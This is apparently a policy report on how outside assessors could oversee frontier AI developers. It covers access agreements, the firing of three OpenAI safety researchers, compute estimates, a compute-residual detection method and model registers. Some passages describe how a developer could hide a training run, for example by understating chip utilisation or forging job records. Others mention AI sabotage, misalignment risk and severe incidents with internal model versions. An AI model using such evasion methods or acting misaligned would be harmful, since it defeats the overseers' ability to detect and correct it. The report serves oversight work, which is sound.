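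OpenAI also decides whom Apollo may speak to. If an employee not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. But an employee with a worry may not want the company to know who raised it, and the assessor has no reason to ask to speak to someone whose work nobody has mentioned.

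### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's terms

In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI has opened a good deal, including source code, training data, unreleased models and discussions with the engineers responsible. It told Boise State Public Radio that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Ordinary employees don't see everything either, since large companies often restrict sensitive projects to the people working on them.

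Even so, the published terms do not meet the pledge. They give assessors access to some of what a researcher uses, for one agreed purpose, which resembles the access of a contractor. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's Slack, where its staff message one another, and that an employee does not need permission to speak to a colleague. The agreements are also short and cover narrow subjects, and thezvi adds that none of them provides for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment is narrower than the survey METR had proposed.

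Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is more critical, though the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. The article objects that OpenAI approves the members of some research teams and can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Each ground is reasonable in some cases, but together they let OpenAI decide most disputes about access, and an assessor can respond only by describing the limits in its report.

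The earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack suggests that investigators can miss evidence when the scope of their access is fixed. METR and Redwood at first had two days at OpenAI. They reported gaps in the data, returned twice, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the third visit, which a strict two-day agreement would not have allowed.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment that METR ran in February and March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Without disclosing any secrets, METR also told readers that, except where the report indicated otherwise, the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions.

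xAI has given METR access and tokens, meaning free use of its models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. All three companies signed the White House accord, so they have accepted the principle of independent evaluation. An assessor who wanted to compare the five developers would still need similar access to each, because a company that admits nobody will have fewer published faults than one that admits METR.

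### Who controls the findings

As late as 5 October, The Indian Express reported, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, even though Amodei's September essay and OpenAI's reply to it had seemed to settle who would control the findings. OpenAI's reply had endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors. By 8 October the talks with Anthropic had become easier.

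Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models operate. Inexperienced evaluators may well misread what they see, but a right to comment before publication would deal with this without giving the company a veto.

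OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Its agreements had been stricter only months earlier. METR needed approval for its June post, and in the summer pilot METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions, though they expected more openness in future. The agreement with Apollo improves on both.

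In September, evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publication without long delays, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. For studies of unreleased models, it wanted the kind of access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would have, according to Mother Jones.

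METR's proposal conflicts with OpenAI's approach mainly over scope. OpenAI wants each assessment to begin with an agreed scope, and it grants access based on that scope. This is sensible for testing a particular claim, such as whether monitors catch a certain kind of misbehaviour. But assessors of a whole developer cannot know in advance which records will matter, and a company that sets the scope can leave out the subjects it least wants examined without having to refuse any requests.

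### Money and dependence

Assessors can lose their independence through payment as well as contract terms. METR accepts no compensation for risk assessments, though it accepts free use of models. METR (2026) reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so no developer can threaten it by withholding a fee.

Commercial firms can have a financial reason not to offend the developers they assess. Faculty, for example, belongs to a company that sells consulting and may hope for more work from a client. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is still awkward for an assessor to criticise a company that might one day buy it. Disclosing such ties would help readers judge the findings, and OpenAI has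 said that assessors should disclose conflicts of interest.

Assessors who are financially independent of a developer still depend on it for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood stood by their findings but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They also changed its emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. A written right to publish cannot prevent this kind of restraint, because assessors impose it on themselves. They would have less reason to do so under longer agreements that a company could not end over an unwelcome finding.

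A developer also gains influence by choosing its assessor. Anthropic compared its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Both arrangements provide daily access, but banks, unlike Anthropic, do not choose their inspectors or negotiate their powers.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 1 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information, partly in work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The three, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, had all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation.

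Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking intellectual property. The three fired researchers wrote in an open letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside monitors.

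OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that an investigation had found clear policy violations and a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described. They wrote that the dismissals were not about safety concerns and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising them. The full statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also renews OpenAI's commitment to embedding outside assessors.

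The public evidence does not show which account is right, because OpenAI has not described what the three shared and they deny any serious wrongdoing. Even if OpenAI acted fairly, employees who do not know which conversation got their colleagues fired will probably say less to outsiders, including assessors. A company could make staff less afraid to talk by putting in writing what they may tell assessors and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

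### Showing more without losing secrets

Companies can protect information by controlling what leaves their premises, which lets them show assessors more on site. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood's researchers used devices that OpenAI issued and kept on its premises, and someone accompanied them while they were there. Charnock, Tlaie and their co-authors list similar methods from other industries, including reading rooms for documents, temporary accounts that expire automatically, and logs of every file an assessor opens.

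Software can also limit what each side discloses. A company can let testers run certain analyses of a model's internals through an online interface without handing over the model itself. The interface needs careful design, because detailed outputs such as word probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture. An assessor can also run a test in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer, without either side disclosing its data to the other. Enclaves still need improvement before companies can use them reliably for very large computations.

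Assessors also have to protect secrets. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to each unreleased model by an animal codename. Only the researchers involved in a model's evaluation can see its answers. METR also tells its staff to make overall statements about a developer, such as that it has nothing close to a certain ability, only in official communications. Developers have some reason for concern, because attackers stole one of METR's access keys in 2026. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

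Some protections limit an assessment more than others. Requiring an assessor to use a company device that stays on site hardly affects what they can learn. An escort who sits in on interviews protects secrets but may discourage people from answering openly. Reuters' sources mentioned a proposal to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Applying it to individuals would reduce leaks with little effect on assessments, but applying it to whole organisations would prevent METR from comparing Anthropic with OpenAI.

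The hardest conflict is over "least privilege", the security rule that people should see only what their task requires. The rule works well for a tester examining one model. But an assessor looking for projects that Larkfield left off its list cannot name the necessary files in advance, so the rule would hide those projects. Larkfield could instead let a few people search its job records and project lists on its own machines, log every search, and review only the notes they wanted to take out.

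## Estimating a developer's compute and accounting for its use

Assessors can use job records to see what Larkfield's chips were doing, but only for the chips the records cover. To calculate the compute residual, they need their own estimate of the company's total compute.

Developers rarely publish a list of their chips, so outsiders estimate their compute from buildings, electricity, cooling equipment, purchases and bills. Many of the public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI.

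### Working inwards from the building

The computers in a data centre turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and much of the cooling equipment stands outdoors or on the roof. Analysts at Epoch AI use satellite images to identify the type of cooling, count the units and, in the sharpest images, count the fans on each unit. At a site in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle runs for OpenAI, they identified a row of rectangular units with 24 fans each as air-cooled chillers. They then use a cooling model to estimate how much power the computers use from the number and size of the fans.

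That conversion is rough. The researchers told TechSpot that their estimate of a site's capacity can vary by as much as a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn. According to Epoch AI, a whole site typically draws about 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment, so an assessor who confuses the two figures adds another error of about 30 per cent.

Documents can help where images are hard to read. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio consists of weatherproof tents, space in shared buildings and conventional data centres. beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch's analysts estimated the site's capacity by combining images of the cooling equipment with land-use maps and permits for gas turbines.

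The next step is to estimate the chips from the power. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which compares a chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI judged that the first building at Google's site in Omaha was in operation by April 2024, six months after its roof was complete. It estimated that the building had 79 megawatts of power and 40,000 H100-equivalents. By May 2026 it estimated 237 megawatts and 199,000 H100-equivalents for the whole site, and it projects 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100-equivalents when the site is finished. Compute per megawatt would be more than four times as high at the finished site as in the first building, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Satellite images don't show which generation of chips is inside, so the analysts infer it partly from what was on sale at the time.

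Other researchers cannot fully check these readings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's published method explains the energy calculations but not how to analyse the images.

### Following the sales and the bills

Researchers can estimate compute from chip sales without finding the buildings that house the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage to estimate how many chips each manufacturer had sold. It divides Nvidia's sales among the largest buyers according to each buyer's share of Nvidia's revenue, adjusting for what the buyers report spending on equipment.

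A chip that a company has bought may not be running yet. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that chips go into use between half a quarter and two quarters after they are sold. Because purchases were growing fast, that delay implies Google was running only about 69 per cent of the chips it owned at the end of 2025. Larkfield's growing stock therefore has a quite plausible innocent explanation, which is that half the chips were waiting for a power connection.

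For a company that rents its chips, assessors can divide its cloud bill by the rental price:

$$\text{chips} = \frac{\text{spending per year}}{\text{price per chip-hour} \times 8{,}760\ \text{hours}}.$$

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2024 Anthropic was spending $3.58 billion a year on compute at about $1.95 an hour for each H100-equivalent, which comes to roughly 209,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate is weakest on price, which varies with the type of chip and the length of the contract. In the third quarter of 2026, when demand exceeded its capacity, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute at prices well above those of its long-term agreements, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. An assessor who divided that $5 billion by the long-term price would overestimate how many chips the company had.

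OpenAI is the best case for comparing methods because it has disclosed its total power, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates from the last figure that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate from spending is about a third higher than the one from power.

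The evidence on Anthropic is less consistent. OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending that year was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's. Perhaps Anthropic's capacity grew late in the year, or its chips were cheaper. OpenAI's estimate may also be biased, because Anthropic is a competitor. Epoch AI used the power figure with a wide margin of error and checked it against Amazon's campus in Indiana, where Anthropic appears to be the main or only user of about 470,000 H100-equivalents. The campus makes a very low total for Anthropic unlikely, but it doesn't confirm the 1.4 gigawatts.

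### Estimates for five developers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates of the compute that five developers were using at the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90 per cent range | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | What its power figure covers, and its mix of chips |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Its share of Google's chips |
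| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Reliance on a competitor's power estimate |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Its share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | How much of a new cluster was running |

The researchers produce the ranges by giving each uncertain input a spread of plausible values and running the calculation many times with values drawn from those spreads. Each range leaves out the lowest and highest 5 per cent of results. But the researchers choose the spreads themselves, and they call their assumption about how Meta divides its chips "pretty rough". If they have misjudged an input, the true figure could fall outside the range more than one time in ten.

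The estimates also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI. At that pace it grows by 10 per cent in less than a month, so an assessor who compares December's chips with a declaration covering the following spring will greatly underestimate the developer's capacity. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

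### Rented and shared capacity

Epoch AI estimates that five large technology companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a cluster's location does not necessarily reveal its users, because many clusters are available remotely through cloud services. The Omaha entry lists Google DeepMind as the user but labels this "speculative".

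A data centre's tenant can change without any change to the building. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis that SpaceX owns, and part of its neighbour, Colossus 2. By mid-2026 the two sites held around 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI thinks about 1.1 million of these remained available to SpaceXAI. An assessor who missed the contract would have overestimated SpaceXAI's capacity by about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or more than a quarter, and underestimated Anthropic's by the same number.

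Sharing inside one company is harder to unravel, because no contract records it. For Google DeepMind, the researchers start with 3.4 million H100-equivalents in operation across Google. About half serve Google's cloud business, of which they assign DeepMind 35 per cent, since businesses use its Gemini models through the cloud. They assign it 57 per cent of the other half, which also supports advertising, search and maps. DeepMind's share is then

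$$0.5\times0.35 + 0.5\times0.57 = 0.46,$$

or about 1.6 million. Google has stated only that its cloud business takes around half. The two DeepMind percentages involve what Epoch AI calls "significant guesswork", and an assessor with access to Google's internal allocation records could replace them with facts in an afternoon.

Cloud companies also run developers' models for their own customers. Microsoft's chips for running OpenAI's models may have amounted to as much as 25 per cent of OpenAI's own fleet. OpenAI may have had no power to move those chips to research, which is a reason to leave them out of its capacity. Assessors have to count both the chips and the customer requests they serve, or neither. If they left out the chips but counted the requests, they would overstate how much of OpenAI's compute was accounted for and could miss an undeclared project.

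### Where the compute goes

A developer uses compute in four main ways. It trains models for release, runs experiments, serves customers, and runs models for its own staff and research. Assessors can check some of the declared amounts by simple arithmetic. Training a language model takes roughly six operations for each parameter the model uses, for each token (a word or part of a word) that it processes, and answering a question takes roughly two. A model that uses 500 billion parameters and trains on 30 trillion tokens therefore needs about

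$$6 \times (5\times10^{11}) \times (3\times10^{13}) = 9\times10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

If the developer declared half or twice that amount, the assessor would ask why.

The published figures combine some of these uses. Using press reports, Epoch AI divides Anthropic's 2025 compute spending into $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for running models. The total, $6.8 billion, is less than the $7.3 billion Anthropic later gave in its draft prospectus, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. The two totals may define infrastructure differently, but the $500 million difference is enough to rent many chips. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025.

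In March 2026, Epoch AI found that the final training runs for released models used less than half of the research compute at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. A developer that declared only those runs would leave a large share of its compute unexplained, even if it had hidden nothing. A developer could also hide a large run by recording it as hundreds of small experiments. To detect this, assessors would need to check when those jobs ran, which chips they used and whether each one started from the saved results of another.

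Internal use can change fastest. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the value of the work OpenAI's researchers give to coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, it grows eightfold in a quarter, so a figure from the start of a quarter may be badly wrong by the end. Anthropic manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to the prospectus as quoted by Tom's Hardware. Assessors of such a company need an account in chip-hours that shows which chips each job ran on and when, because they cannot assign whole buildings to training or to serving customers.

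### Calculating the residual

The compute available over a period is

$$\text{available FLOP} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{seconds}.$$

Utilisation is the average share of peak speed that the chips achieve. It is always below 100 per cent because chips wait for data, break down or stand idle between jobs. Peak speed itself depends on the precision of the numbers being processed. An H100 can perform about $2\times10^{15}$ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which Epoch uses for its figures, but only about half as many on the more precise 16-bit numbers that developers often use in training. An estimate based on the wrong peak speed will therefore be about double or half the correct value.

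Ostmere is a second invented developer, larger than Larkfield. Assessors estimate that it has 100,000 chips with a peak speed of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second and an average utilisation of 40 per cent. Over 90 days, it has

$$10^5 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 7.8\times10^6 \approx 3.1\times10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Ostmere declares $9\times10^{25}$ FLOP for training its next model, $5\times10^{25}$ for experiments, $1.1\times10^{26}$ for customers and $3\times10^{25}$ for internal use. These add up to $2.8\times10^{26}$, which leaves a compute residual of $3\times10^{25}$ FLOP, three times the European threshold for a model with systemic risk.

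Before accusing Ostmere of anything, the assessors have to consider their own errors. Suppose their chip count has a typical error of 10 per cent and their utilisation figure one of 15 per cent. If the errors are independent, they combine in the same way as the measurement errors in a nuclear material balance:

$$\sqrt{0.10^2+0.15^2}\approx0.18, \qquad 0.18 \times 3.1\times10^{26} \approx 5.6\times10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

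This is one standard deviation, meaning the estimate will be within that distance of the truth about two-thirds of the time. Ostmere's residual is about half that, so it could easily be an error in the estimate.

If the assessors accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of cases where nothing is missing, they should raise an alarm when the residual exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, or $9.2\times10^{25}$ FLOP. Suppose that Ostmere had secretly carried out a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP. The residual would on average be $10^{26}$ FLOP, which is just above the alarm level. Because errors in the estimate would often push it below that level, the assessors would detect the run in only about 55 per cent of cases.

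The next table shows how better measurements would change the result, still with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

| Situation | One standard deviation (FLOP) | Alarm level (FLOP) | Chance of detecting a hidden run of $10^{26}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original errors | $5.6\times10^{25}$ | $9.2\times10^{25}$ | 55% |
| Chips counted exactly | $4.7\times10^{25}$ | $7.7\times10^{25}$ | 69% |
| Utilisation measured exactly | $3.1\times10^{25}$ | $5.1\times10^{25}$ | 94% |
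| Both errors halved | $2.8\times10^{25}$ | $4.6\times10^{25}$ | 97% |
| Company ten times larger, both errors halved | $2.8\times10^{26}$ | $4.6\times10^{26}$ | 10% |

Learning the utilisation of the chips at Ostmere would help more than counting every chip, but utilisation is harder to obtain from outside. Epoch AI does not model it and estimates only the capacity available to each developer.

The last row is the most discouraging. The hidden run would occupy about 32,000 chips for 90 days, which is a third of Ostmere's stock but only 3 per cent of a million chips. The error grows with the size of the company, but the run does not. A 10 per cent chance of an alarm is hardly better than the 5 per cent chance when nothing is hidden, so the assessors would learn almost nothing whether or not there was an alarm. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each had more than a million H100-equivalents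 at the end of 2025.

The calculation works better for larger gaps. With the same percentage errors, the alarm level for Larkfield's 60,000 chips would be about 18,000 chips. Its 25,000 unexplained chips are well above that, so the assessors would have good reason to ask for an explanation.

### Making the account harder to cheat

Assessors can make a large training run easier to detect at a large company by keeping a separate account for each site. Suppose the company with a million chips has ten sites like Ostmere's and declares its uses at each one. The assessors set a stricter alarm level at each site to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent. With both errors halved, and errors independent between sites, they would detect a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP at a single site about 84 per cent of the time. The company could spread the run across all ten sites to avoid detection, but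 training one model across distant sites is technically harder and creates unusual traffic between them.

Repeated checks produce more false alarms. If each check has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, assessors who examine five developers every quarter should expect about one false alarm a year even if every developer is honest. An alarm is therefore only a reason to request job records and electricity readings.

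The percentages above also assume that errors are accidental. Suppose Ostmere did hide a run of $10^{26}$ and declared its other uses, $2.1\times10^{26}$, truthfully. It could eliminate the residual by persuading the assessors that its chips achieve only 27 per cent of peak speed instead of 40. Low utilisation is common enough to make this claim plausible. Alternatively, Ostmere could exaggerate how much compute its customers used. To rule out both, assessors would need measurements that Ostmere does not control and a way to check its declared uses.

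### Four questions about declared and hidden compute

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* offers a framework to account for how compute is used. Baker and his co-authors wrote it for governments that might one day agree to limits on AI but would not trust each other to keep them. They ask two questions about declared uses of compute and two about undeclared uses.

| Question | What a check needs | What is possible now |
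|---|---|---|
| Did the developer train and use its models as it claims? | Code, data and saved results, with trusted computers to repeat part of the work | Repeating samples of work with the company's help; methods for detecting faked code and data need research |
| Do the models and data have the required properties? | The actual model and a secure place to test it | Testing with the company's help; secure testing between rivals needs new equipment |
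| Are known data centres doing undeclared work? | A full chip count, readings of power or network traffic, and a prediction of what each declared job should produce | Rough accounts like Ostmere's; predicting utilisation and power use is an open problem |
| Are there hidden data centres? | Satellite images, suppliers' records, inspections and a way to trace chips | Images, public records and tips, which can all miss a site |

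The compute residual addresses the third question, but it is only as reliable as the answer to the first. If Ostmere records a secret run as customer use, its account will still balance. A hidden data centre would not affect the residual, because it would be missing from both the chip count and the declared uses.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to answer the four questions. One relies on security features built into chips, which could keep a protected record of the work each chip does. Two use devices outside the chips, one to intercept data passing between chips and the other to measure things like electricity use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies.

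The human methods need the least preparation. Their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal or practised at lying those people are, which is hard to measure. These methods may also fail at the same time, since a company that frightens its engineers out of using a whistleblower channel will probably have frightened them before an interview as well. The technical methods could eventually be more precise, but many of the devices do not exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around these methods until research and equipment improve substantially. They are confident that this progress is achievable, based on existing literature, their own analysis and 18 expert interviews.

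Assessors of a private company can use simpler tools, because they face a less capable opponent and may have its consent. They can start with electricity meters. If each of Ostmere's chips draws about one kilowatt, including cooling, a hidden run on 32,000 chips would add roughly 32 megawatts to its power demand. The assessors could get hourly readings directly from the electricity supplier and compare them with the job records. They could also use the readings to test a claim of low utilisation, because idle chips draw much less power than busy ones, though chips waiting for data can still use a lot.

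Meters cannot show whether compute is being used for training or for serving customers. To check, assessors could rerun a small part of some randomly chosen declared jobs and compare the results with the saved ones. They could also compare declared customer use with billing records, and ask engineers in private what was running during any hours that do not match. These checks would probably expose a careless omission at Ostmere, but a company willing to forge its job records and coach its engineers would be much more likely to evade them.

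## Tracing a developer's models and judging its plans

Even a complete account of Larkfield's chips would not show what its models can do or what the company intends to do next. To find out, assessors can examine its models in order of maturity, with less evidence available at each stage. They start with the models it has released, then look at those it uses only internally, those still in training, and those it has only planned.

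### From released models to planned ones

Assessors have the most evidence about released models, because the developer publishes a system card and outsiders can test the product. Testers' records give assessors dates that do not come from the developer alone. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations since March 2023. Twelve were partnerships with the developer, and the other three covered Chinese models that anyone can download. A company can change a product after a test, so assessors need to know which version the testers had.

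News of an internal model sometimes leaks before the developer announces it. In March 2026 a data leak exposed a draft announcement of the model that became Claude Mythos Preview, and Fortune (2026) reported it twelve days before Anthropic announced the model. The draft described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. A leaked draft is good evidence that a model exists, but weaker evidence of how capable it is, because the draft was written to promote the model.

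Documents about one version of a model can also reveal others. Anthropic noted that nearly all the severe incidents it found with Mythos Preview involved earlier internal versions, according to IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. An assessor can infer that the company ran several versions before the one outsiders saw.

There are fewer documents about models still in training. A European notification may give the Commission early warning of a large run, and rising electricity use may show that one has begun. Companies sometimes mention such models in passing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* disclosed that the company had paused some higher-risk training on "pre-release models" for several weeks. Readers learned that these models existed, but not what they could do. Even a reliably reported training run may not produce a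 model, because the run can fail or the company can abandon it.

For planned models, outsiders depend on announcements, contracts and whatever budgets the company is willing to share.

### Building a register of models

Assessors can keep one list with a line for each model, and update the line as the model moves from plan to release. Each line should give the version, the model it was developed from, the dates when training began and ended, the training compute, and the dates of first use inside and outside the company. It should also describe the model's main uses and permissions, and cite a source for each fact. An assessor using only public sources could have written these lines about Anthropic by November 2026.

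| Model | Stage | How outsiders learned of it | Known use inside Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released | System card and product | Its most used model in February |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Limited preview | Leak in March, announcement in April | Wider use as an agent only after a 24-hour review |
| Model 1 | Internal | Risk report in August | No wide use expected |
| Model 2 | Internal; training ended in July | Risk report in August | Heavy use for coding, agents and data generation |
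| Models 3 and 4 | Internal; training ended between August and October | METR's assessment in November | Used by staff |

The training dates come from METR's assessment, as reported by The Indian Express, which also mentions a 2022 model that Anthropic never released. The table omits training compute because Anthropic does not publish it.

With access to job records, assessors could compare the register with the compute account. Every large training run should have an entry in the register, even if it records only that the run failed. If a run has no entry, the company may have left out a model. A model in the register with no matching run suggests that the compute account is incomplete, perhaps because the company trained the model on rented chips.

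Anthropic published its own inventory in its February *Risk Report* (2026). The inventory has only eight entries, one of which covers all the models Anthropic used solely inside the company. Anthropic stated that none of these was more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time.

Grouping models this way is sensible because a developer makes many minor variants, but the company decides which variants are minor. By its own account, Anthropic had not evaluated the models that it and its customers had adapted for particular purposes, and it did not monitor how people used the versions it supplied for national security work on classified networks. An assessor could pick a few models at random from each group and check whether they belong there.

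### Guessing at models nobody has declared

Anthropic also wrote in February that it uses its frontier models internally before releasing them. Outsiders should therefore assume that a leading developer usually has an unreleased model. They need to know how far ahead it is and what the company does with it, but public clues are poor evidence of either.

A long interval between releases might mean that a developer is keeping its best model for itself, but assessors need a complete list of releases to measure the interval. METR's list of evaluations includes OpenAI models in February, April, August and November 2025, then none for 219 days, until June 2026. The version numbers on either side of the gap, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, suggest that OpenAI released other models in between that are not on METR's list. Someone who mistook it for a list of releases might suspect that OpenAI was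 hiding a model.

Even a real gap has several possible causes, such as a failed run, a shortage of chips or extra safety work. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that a company is or is not holding back a much stronger model. If a long gap occurs in 80 per cent of cases when the company is doing so and in 40 per cent when it is not, seeing one raises the probability to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.4}\approx 0.67.$$

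That would justify asking the company a question, but not accusing it of anything.

Analysts can also extend the trend in published test scores to estimate what a company's best internal model should be able to do, but this can mislead, as the case of Model 2 shows. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8 per cent, against 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. A forecast based on the index would have been nearly right about Model 2's general ability but would have missed the improvement that matters most for automating research. The research test also has odd results, since the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8 per cent, higher than Mythos 5.

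Staff statements are also hard to interpret. Anthropic told reporters that it routinely trains "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If an engineer hints at an unreleased model, that model could be one of these experiments or the system that now writes much of the company's code. An assessor can use the hint to decide whom to interview, but should not enter the model in the register until there is better evidence.

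### What testing a checkpoint adds

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from one point in its training. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. Assessors can record the results of such a test in the register beside the developer's description. Testing two checkpoints from the same run would also show them how fast the model is improving. Comparing the tested checkpoint with the released product would show whether the company changed the model after the test.

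Testers who use an online interface cannot be certain which model is answering them. Anthropic may have part of a solution. Its *Previous goals* (2026) reports that the company has built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The prototype was meant to protect against attackers who might tamper with Anthropic's models, but assessors could use the same method. A company would give them a digital fingerprint of each model's weights for the register, and the check would show whether the registered model had produced the answers. Someone other than the company would have to run the check, or at least inspect it.

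### Anthropic's risk reports

The risk reports that Anthropic introduced in 2026 come closest to a developer's own account of all its models. They are part of the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's policy for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic expects to publish one every three to six months. It described the first, from February, as covering its "activities as a whole", including models it runs only internally. That report dealt with sabotage by AI models, automated research, and known and novel chemical or biological weapons. For each, Anthropic judged how much risk its own models add, and how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices.

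If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between two reports, it has to publish a discussion of how the model changes the analysis. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company missed its own deadline for Mythos Preview. The argument depends on when the model counted as publicly deployed, which can be unclear for a limited preview. A register that records separate dates for first internal use, first outside use and general release would help settle such disputes.

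The second report, published on 14 August, covered events up to 15 July. In it, Anthropic revealed that its staff heavily used an internal model, Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which the company had no plans to release. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue something other than what their developers intended, from "very low" to "low". No law had required it to publish so much about an unreleased model.

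The reports cover the later stages much less well. thezvi points out that the August report assesses misalignment risk only from existing models, although it considers how they might affect future ones. Model 3 finished training within weeks of the report's publication, and Model 4 followed soon after. Anthropic may have assessed both internally, but the public had no comparable account of them until METR's assessment in November. Later release documents can also rely on the older assessment. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 refers readers to the August report for the reasons behind its misalignment rating.

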